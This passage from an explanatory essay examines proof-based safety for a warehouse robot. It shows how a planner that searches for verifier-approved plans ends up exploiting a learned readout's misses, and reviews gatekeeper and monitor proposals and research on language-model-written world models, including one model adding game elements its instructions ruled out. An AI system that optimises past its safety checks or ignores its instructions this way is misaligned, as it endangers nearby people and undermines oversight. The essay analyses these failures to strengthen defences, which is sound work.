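At every harmful step, the readout outputs either "yes" or "no". The probability of a harmful step with a "yes" is at most δ + η. For a harmful step with a "no", the probability is at most q at each of T steps, so at most Tq in total. Therefore

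P(harm within T steps) ≤ δ + η + Tq.

Suppose the verifier proves a bound of one in a million for 1,000 steps, and the silent-harm rate is one in 100,000 per step. Then Tq is 0.01, so even with a perfect world model the bound on harm is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 times the proved figure. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes of driving. A stronger proof would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the risk comes from the readout.

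The bound is somewhat pessimistic because mistakes tend to come in runs. If the readout always misses a person for ten steps in a row, the sum counts each incident ten times, so the chance of harm is at most about 0.1 per cent, which is still 1,000 times the proved figure.

The engineers could try to reduce q. Suppose a person is close in one step out of 1,000, and the robot moves fast whenever the readout outputs "no". A silent-harm rate of one in 100,000 then means that the readout misses one nearby person in 100. For Tq to be as small as the proved bound, the readout could miss only one in a million. To establish this by the 3/n rule, the engineers would have to test the readout on about three million independent dangerous cases without a miss.

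The earlier estimate by Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives a similar figure for a different kind of error, where ε is the chance per step that the world model is wrong. If ε is one in 100,000, our confidence after 1,000 steps is about 99 per cent. But a world model can predict every latent state correctly while the readout misses the person in all of them, so an estimate of ε from prediction errors alone leaves out the readout's mistakes. If ε and q were both one in 100,000, the total risk over those 1,000 steps could be about 2 per cent.

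### Planners that search for approved plans

The silent-harm rate depends on which states the robot visits, as well as on the readout. Engineers might measure it on logs from an older controller, but the new planner will probably visit different states, because when the verifier rejects a plan, the planner searches for another that the verifier will accept.

Suppose the planner considers 10,000 plans for a delivery. In 1,000 of them, the robot takes a short cut past a worker at full speed, and the readout misses the worker in ten of these. The verifier rejects the other 990 short cuts and approves the ten, along with 9,000 slower plans that are safe. An approved plan chosen at random would be dangerous about 0.1 per cent of the time. But the planner chooses the fastest approved plan, so it always takes one of the ten dangerous short cuts.

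A more thorough search makes this more likely. If the readout misses the worker in each short cut independently with probability 1 per cent, the probability that at least one of N short cuts gets through is

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

This is about 10 per cent for ten short cuts, 63 per cent for 100 and nearly 100 per cent for 1,000. The readout is equally accurate in all three cases.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but fail when a system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are good at planning. The planner can make the proxy fail without any intention to deceive, as long as it prefers fast plans and tries enough of them.

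A warehouse robot can choose a route on which a shelf hides the worker's vest from the camera, even though it can't change individual pixels. The planner can also exploit errors in the learned dynamics, for example by choosing actions that make the predicted worker turn into a stack of boxes. Search can therefore increase the model's error η as well as the silent-harm rate q.

The engineers should therefore measure q with the planner, the verifier and the readout running together. They could put moving mannequins in the aisles and use a laser scanner to record when one was close. They would have to repeat this whenever they retrained the readout or gave the planner more time to search. Retraining the readout on the failures they find should help, but the planner will then search among the failures that remain.

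### Defences of the proof

The most general defence is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a proof makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument about world models, where it is often convincing. Anyone can read and dispute the assumption that a robot can brake within 40 centimetres, but nobody can tell from reading a learned predicate's 192 weights and offset whether it picks out nearby people, as the proof assumes.

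The engineers have to test that assumption instead. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that empirical tests rely on strong assumptions, for instance that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. They give this as a reason to go beyond testing and prove safety relative to a world model, but a proof that contains a learned predicate still depends on the same kind of test. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend including uncertainty about the world model in the verification. If the engineers also included uncertainty about the predicate, the risk stated in their certificate would be about 1 per cent instead of one in a million.

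Another defence is to use several predicates and slow down if any of them outputs "yes". Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Two readouts that each miss one person in 100 would then both miss the same person only once in 10,000, and Tq would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

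Independence is hard to achieve, however. If a pallet hides one nearby person in 1,000 from both readouts, the joint miss rate can't fall below one in 1,000, even if the engineers add more readouts like them. Two readouts of the same latent state also both miss anything the encoder leaves out. A laser scanner would be much more independent, but the verifier needs predictions of what the scanner will detect, so the engineers would also need a world model for the scanner. The planner's search weakens this defence too. If both readouts miss one short cut in 10,000, a planner that tries 1,000 short cuts has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one they both miss.

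The engineers can also lower the threshold at which the readout outputs "yes". Suppose its score has a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 when nobody is near and 4 when someone is. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the trade-off is:

| People the readout misses | Empty scenes in which the robot slows down |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 77% |

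This is an improvement if the engineers can accept a slow robot, but it only helps with people whose scores are a little too low. If a hidden worker gets the same score as an empty aisle, any threshold low enough to detect the worker also slows the robot in every empty aisle with that score. The method also assumes a normal distribution, and this assumption matters most in the extreme tail, where the engineers have the fewest cases. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that thresholds calibrated by testing are not formal guarantees, even when engineers have verified the logic that uses them.

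The remaining defence is to monitor the robot while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if they appear, handing control to a trustworthy backup system. They also suggest approving the system only for a limited time and then verifying it again. Repeated verification reduces the model's error because each new rollout starts from fresh observations, but it doesn't reduce the total silent harm. A hundred ten-step certificates contain as many chances to miss a person as one 1,000-step certificate.

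A monitor helps only if it detects the readout's mistakes. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tested a monitor based on the same kind of concept comparisons as Con_spec. For each image, the monitor evaluates all 324 ordered pairs of 18 concepts and checks whether the results look more like those for correctly classified images or those for misclassified ones. Detection accuracy was about 80 per cent, both for ordinary misclassifications and for images altered to fool the classifier.

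If a monitor caught 80 per cent of the silent harms in time, the risk in the warehouse example would fall from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. An accuracy of 80 per cent doesn't guarantee this, because accuracy also counts the images that the monitor rightly lets through. That reduction would be worth having, but the remaining risk would still be 2,000 times the proved bound. The result also comes from a classifier with ten classes such as "truck" and "frog", so it is weak evidence about detecting nearby people. Hu and colleagues describe the method as complementary to other approaches to safety assurance.

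A laser scanner that triggers the brakes would be a better monitor for the warehouse, because it doesn't depend on the camera or the latent state. It would need to detect people early enough for the robot to slow down. But if it did so reliably, the safety case would rest mostly on the scanner and the brakes, and much less on the proof about the learned predicate.

### Whether such a proof is a guarantee

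Some critics doubt that formal verification can guarantee anything about AI in the physical world. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that many of the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model well enough for a proof to cover them. Learned predicates clearly show this gap between symbols and the world, because a proof that uses the symbol "person" depends on a classifier to link that symbol to actual people.

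Zheng and colleagues, including Neider, who co-invented specification networks, are more optimistic but accept much of this criticism. They want engineers to verify the parts of a system that they can specify precisely, rather than try to prove a large learned model correct. They also think the translation from neural outputs into symbols needs its own evidence, because an error there can leave the data in the right format while making all the later reasoning invalid. For example, a perception system might report "no pedestrian" in the format the verifier requires when a pedestrian is in full view.

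They recommend that such a system also report its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and output "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. The warehouse engineers could add "unknown" to their readout as a third answer and treat it like "yes". This would help with blurred images and poor light, but not with a visitor whom the readout confidently misses.

Supporters can reply that engineers already trust calculations about imperfect models, including models of bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. However, a learned predicate is harder to measure in the cases that matter than the strength of steel, which engineers can measure directly. A planner, unlike traffic on a bridge, also searches for the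 predicate's weaknesses.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee relative to a specification and a world model, so a proof about the readout can count as one. Calling the robot "guaranteed safe" on that basis is still misleading unless the certificate includes a credible estimate of q. The proof does rule out some real dangers, such as a plan to drive at full speed past a worker whom the readout has detected, which an unverified planner might produce.

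Engineers can sometimes remove the learned predicate from the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the safety of the whole system when it is difficult to specify what each learned component should do. In the warehouse, the rule could require the robot to slow down whenever a laser scanner detects anything within one metre. The engineers would then need to establish the scanner's error rate and the robot's braking distance, but would not need to check a learned concept of a person. However, the robot would also slow down beside every box and shelf. The engineers could not make a similar substitution in the rule "call for help if a person is lying in an aisle".

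## Formal world models written by AI and checked by people

Most of the difficulties so far come from starting with a latent state and looking for concepts in it. Engineers could start with the concepts instead, by having a language model write the world model as a program with named variables. For the warehouse, a very simple one might be:

```
def step(state, action):
    state.robot.position += action.velocity * 0.1
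    for worker in state.workers:
        worker.position += worker.velocity * 0.1
    return state
```

Each call to the program advances the simulated robot and workers by a tenth of a second. The verifier can compute the distance to every worker directly, in both present and predicted states, so the safety rule needs no probe. People can also read the program and notice its faults, such as the assumption that every worker walks in a straight line forever.

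### Proposals for readable world models

Once human experts have fully audited such a program, it belongs near the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models. They have in mind probabilistic causal models, which specify how the probability of each named variable depends on its direct causes. A causal model can therefore predict the effect of an intervention, such as fitting the robot with a horn.

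Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification, so it need not describe the whole warehouse. Where feasible, they also ask that it err towards allowing too many possibilities. For example, the program could treat any movement of up to two metres per second as possible, instead of predicting where a worker will walk. If the robot needs half a second to slow down, it must then start slowing when a worker is two metres away, plus the distance the robot travels in that time. The auditors would have to check only the speed limit and the braking time, although a running visitor would exceed the limit.

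Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed keeping many explicit theories instead of one. An AI would estimate how probable each theory is given the data, and a guardrail would compute

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose the warehouse logs support two theories. The first, which has a probability of 99 per cent, is that workers always step aside for the robot. The second, which has a probability of 1 per cent, is that they step aside only if they have heard it, and that a fast move past a worker causes harm 20 per cent of the time. Averaging over both theories gives a 0.2 per cent risk of harm from that move. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues also studied a more cautious rule, which judges an action by a pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If the second theory counts as plausible, this rule puts the risk at 20 per cent. Neither rule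 helps if the true theory is not among the candidates.

In 2025, Thane Ruthenis posted a more ambitious research agenda for standalone world models on the forum LessWrong. The goal is a training procedure that turns raw data into a symbolic world model that people can read, with no agent attached. The agenda relies on much the same hope as *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, that a good model will contain concepts we recognise.

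### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on formal world models through its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. To build one, AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. The programme's three parts were tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications such as balancing electricity grids. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration of a verified system outperforming existing operations in at least one narrow domain.

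Everything else in this plan relies on the mathematical models, so they "must be audited by teams of humans". The modelling language therefore has to suit both people and proof software. Dalrymple wanted a meta-ontology, a framework in which people and AI can define the kinds of things a model contains, rather than having them fixed in advance. Differential equations are similarly flexible, since they can describe planets or epidemics.

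In May 2026 the programme's current director, Nora Ammann, explained in a second version of *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. General-purpose models will presumably be able to do much of the modelling and proving without special training. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, for instance through secure software and infrastructure.

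One of the programme's four strands of work on tools covers human review, but the argument for the whole programme depends heavily on it. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A proof checker can confirm that the robot is safe if nobody moves faster than two metres per second, but somebody has to judge whether anyone does move faster than that. Ammann wants tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions for reviewers, and monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. These are still goals, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

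The programme's applications begin with cybersecurity. Named variables are less of a problem there than in a warehouse, because a program's variables already have exact values in the computer's memory, while a worker's position has to be measured with a sensor.

### How a language model writes a world model

A language model can also serve as the world model itself, by predicting the next state in words. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from using a language model to write code that makes the predictions. An auditor can read the code and run it again with the same result. *WorldCoder*, a 2024 system by Hao Tang and colleagues, uses a language model to write Python functions for the states, actions, transitions and rewards of a task. Planning with the program takes less computation because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)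 points out, no further calls to the language model are needed once the program is in use.

The first draft often contains errors, so most systems run a loop of writing, testing and repair. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, use this one:

1. Play a few games with random moves and record every state, move and reward.
2. Give a language model the written rules and the recordings, and ask for a program that reproduces the game.
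3. Turn each recorded transition into tests. For example, the program must predict the recorded next state and allow the recorded move.
4. Send the error message from a failed test back to the language model and ask for a repair.
5. Stop when the program passes every test or the budget runs out.

In one version, the system keeps a tree of candidate programs and chooses which to repair next, favouring those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had already combined code repair with tree search. Once the program is finished, a standard game-playing algorithm uses it to plan moves. This method matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the ten were invented for the experiment.

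Card games are harder because players cannot see every card. If the recordings include the hidden cards, the tests can check them. If they don't, Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write a second function that proposes a hidden history, and test only whether the program reproduces what the player saw. A hidden variable can then be wrong and still pass every test, as long as the program's output matches what the player saw. A warehouse program's variable for a worker hidden behind a pallet could be wrong in the same way.

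A single program also becomes hard to write as the world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace it with hundreds of small programs, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Each gives a probability distribution over part of the next state, and the model multiplies them:

P(next state) ∝ P₁^θ₁ × P₂^θ₂ × …

The system fits the weights θ to the recordings, deletes programs with low weights, and repeats this when new recordings arrive. From a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, it learned enough about the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge for a planner to reach the first key. The versions that used WorldCoder or a language model alone scored zero. In Pong, it did better than these alternatives but lost by an average of about 12 points in games played to 21.

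Weights make such a model harder to read than its individual rules. Suppose one rule, with a weight of 1, gives a worker an 80 per cent chance of stopping for the robot, and another, with a weight of 2, gives a 30 per cent chance. The products are 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 for stopping and 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098 for walking on, so the model predicts that the worker will stop only 42 per cent of the time, whereas someone who read only the first rule would expect 80 per cent.

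*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, which gives each rule a precondition, so that a rule about zombies has no effect when there are none. OneLife learned the rules of Crafter, a survival game with many chance events, from a single run without rewards or goals. It was then tested on picking out the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where every wrong candidate broke a rule of the game. It ranked the true state first in 18.7 per cent of cases, compared with 10.8 per cent for PoE-World's method of fitting the weights and none for WorldCoder, which assumes that nothing happens by chance. It also did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios.

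That is progress, but in about four cases out of five, OneLife rated some impossible state at least as highly as the true one. Khan and colleagues also report that it correctly predicted which of two plans was better in each of three scenarios. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### Valid programs that model something else

All of these systems had recordings to test against. If engineers have only a description of a situation, the obvious check left is whether the program runs and is consistent. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, measured how useful this check is. They asked five language models to turn descriptions into formal games that list the players, states, actions, probabilities and observations. They wrote reference models for nine simple games and requested three versions of each of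 these games from each language model, 135 in total.

Of the 135 generated models, 134 passed a mechanical audit for errors such as probabilities that don't add up to one. The researchers then matched each model's players, states and actions to those in the reference, so that different names didn't matter, and compared the two structures for up to three moves. An F1 score combined how much of the reference the generated model reproduced with how much of the generated model the reference justified. The average score was 0.366, the median was 0.178, and only 28 models matched the reference exactly.

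Most of the errors in these games were additions. All 27 world models written by Claude Opus 5 passed the audit, but their average F1 was 0.171, the lowest among the five language models. One of its world models, for a bidding game with two permitted bids, included four bids even though the instructions ruled out inventing any. That world model grew to 101 states. In open-ended situations without fixed rules, four of the five language models tended to leave out expected things instead.

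The language models were also inconsistent. Each received the same request three times with randomness set to zero, yet only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference every time. In another test, naming the country changed the structure of the formal models. All 135 versions of the game models passed an automatic checklist of expected elements, so the checklist could not separate those that matched the reference from those that didn't.

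However, a low F1 doesn't prove that a model is wrong. Suppose the reference has one state for "person nearby", and a generated model has separate states for a person on the left and a person on the right. The score falls, but the rule about slowing down gives the same answer in both models. Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises legitimate differences in granularity. Such differences can also change the number of end states, which was the most common discrepancy. When all five language models depart from the reference, the researchers suspect that the description allows several reasonable models.

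This objection explains some of the low scores but not the extra bids, which change what the players can do. To tell these two kinds of discrepancy apart, Djaffal and colleagues plan to compare models up to bisimulation, which treats states as equivalent if every action leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. The left and right states would then count as one state unless the difference between them affected what happened next. They haven't measured whether the discrepancies lead to worse plans. For the warehouse, the most informative test would be whether two models agree on which plans bring the robot too close to a person.

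### A missing rule that the tests rarely reach

Recordings provide a stronger test than a mechanical audit, but a program can reproduce every recorded transition and still be a poor model to plan with. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) built such a case from a small chess-like game on a five-by-five board. He added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5 per cent of games played with random moves but about half of those between competent planners, which last longer.

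A language model then wrote world models from rules that either included or omitted the tiebreak, using recordings of about 40 random games. Each program that passed the tests played against a planner with the true rules. To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that was correct in every other respect:

| World model | Programs that passed | Win rate (draws count half) |
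|---|---|---|
| True game, playing itself | not tested | 0.495 |
| Written from complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |
| Written by hand, without the tiebreak | not tested | 0.404 |
| Written from rules without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |

All nine incomplete programs that passed came from runs in which no recorded game had ended by the tiebreak. If a rule decides 2.5 per cent of random games, a sample of 40 games has about a 36 per cent chance of including no game decided by it. By the 3/n rule, reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 120 games. For a warehouse event that occurs in one recording out of 10,000, it takes about 30,000 recordings.

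More recordings would let the engineers reject an incomplete program but might not let them repair it. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language models translated the rules they were given into code but did not infer the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. He concludes that completing the description is more effective than adding data.

The experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. Aguilar Martín had to search for a suitable rule, because rules that random play rarely triggered usually made little difference to competent play too. On small games with complete rules, every program that passed the tests was correct, or very nearly so, in the states its planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, he confirmed this by checking all 5,478 reachable states. But a warehouse is more like the tiebreak game than tic-tac-toe, because a planner searching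 for fast routes can reach states that don't appear in ordinary logs.

The natural remedy is to test the program in the situations the planner reaches. In another constructed game, a faulty program made no errors on 2,000 random games but lost every real one. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. The true game supplied the right answers for that test, but in the warehouse the engineers would again need mannequins and a running planner.

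### What reviewers can find

People can find some errors that tests miss. Anyone who knows that the chess-like game has a tiebreak could see in minutes that the program lacks one. But a reviewer who had only the incomplete rules would find that the program followed them perfectly. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know from another source what the code should contain. The engineers could ask warehouse staff to list the things that go wrong before showing them the program, then look for each item in the code.

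The effect of an omission depends on the form of the program. In the program at the start of this section, a velocity that no line updates stays constant, so the model predicts that a worker never stops or turns. In PoE-World, an attribute that no rule predicts is equally likely to have any value. With the second kind of model, the worker's predicted motion would be too uncertain for a verifier to approve a fast move nearby, which is a much safer failure. Neither form helps with something that has no variable, such as a spill.

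Size also limits human review. PoE-World's programs can exceed 4,000 lines. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one careful reading takes 20 hours, which is practical for a warehouse robot but not if the system rewrites its model every day. Small rules are easier to read, but 200 of them form 19,900 pairs that might interact. Reviewers therefore need tools that identify the rules and weights behind a particular prediction.

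Variable names can make a wrong program look right, because the language model gives variables names that fit the description whether or not the calculation does. For example, a variable called `distance_to_person` might hold the distance from the camera instead of the bumper. In an early example from Djaffal and colleagues, the diagram of a generated game looked plausible, but the game's rewards and observations were wrong. It would be safer to give reviewers concrete scenes, have them write down what should happen, and compare their answers with the program's output.

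The engineers could also request several programs and review only the points where the programs give different answers about safety. The inconsistency that Djaffal and colleagues found would then be useful, because each difference marks a decision that the description left open. Comparing programs would not catch an omission that they all share. It is also unknown how well people would judge those differences. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a study in which people label what a model must include, but haven't yet run it.

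### Connecting the names to sensors

Even a perfect program about workers and robots needs something to supply the workers' positions. Tests of transitions can't check whether those positions are supplied correctly. Aguilar Martín had a language model write a version of tic-tac-toe without telling it about a rule that hides information from the players. The program predicted every recorded transition correctly, but only 2 per cent of its predictions about what a player would see were right.

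*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write runnable programs that model Atari games. Much of the work of connecting names to objects in the game is done beforehand. A separate tool, OC-Atari, extracts a list of named objects and their positions, usually from the console's memory. A "skill file" adds the object types, the legal actions and the fixed layout, such as the coordinates of walls. The language model then has to explain only how the named objects move. Without the skill file, its one-step prediction accuracy in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 46 to 24 per cent.

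With all of this help, the program predicted the player's exact position after eight frames for 48.7 per cent of the actions the planner chose, compared with 0.3 per cent for PoE-World. But the planner reached five of the eight subgoals whether it used the program, PoE-World or previews from the real game, so the better predictions made no visible difference to its progress. The measure also covers only the player. Dong and colleagues argue that enemies on fixed routes are easier to predict, but acknowledge that their program can't model random enemy movements. A warehouse test that scored only the robot's own position would likewise leave out the workers.

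Other systems depend on similar preparation. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found OC-Atari unreliable and had to correct it by hand for each of their two games. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that the whole state was available as text, with no hidden variables. A game stores its true state in memory, but a physical setting such as a warehouse has no equivalent record to check a model against.

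The engineers would therefore need a trained detector, or slots with a readout, to fill in the list of workers from camera images. Either one is again a learned predicate with a silent-harm rate, because a visitor whom the detector misses is also missing from every predicted state.

The program does make the detector's task easier. The detector only has to be right about the present image, whereas a readout on a neural latent state has to be right about predicted states many steps ahead. The engineers can test the detector against a laser scanner without running the world model. They can also replace it with a better one without auditing the program again, provided that both detectors use the same definitions of "worker" and "position".
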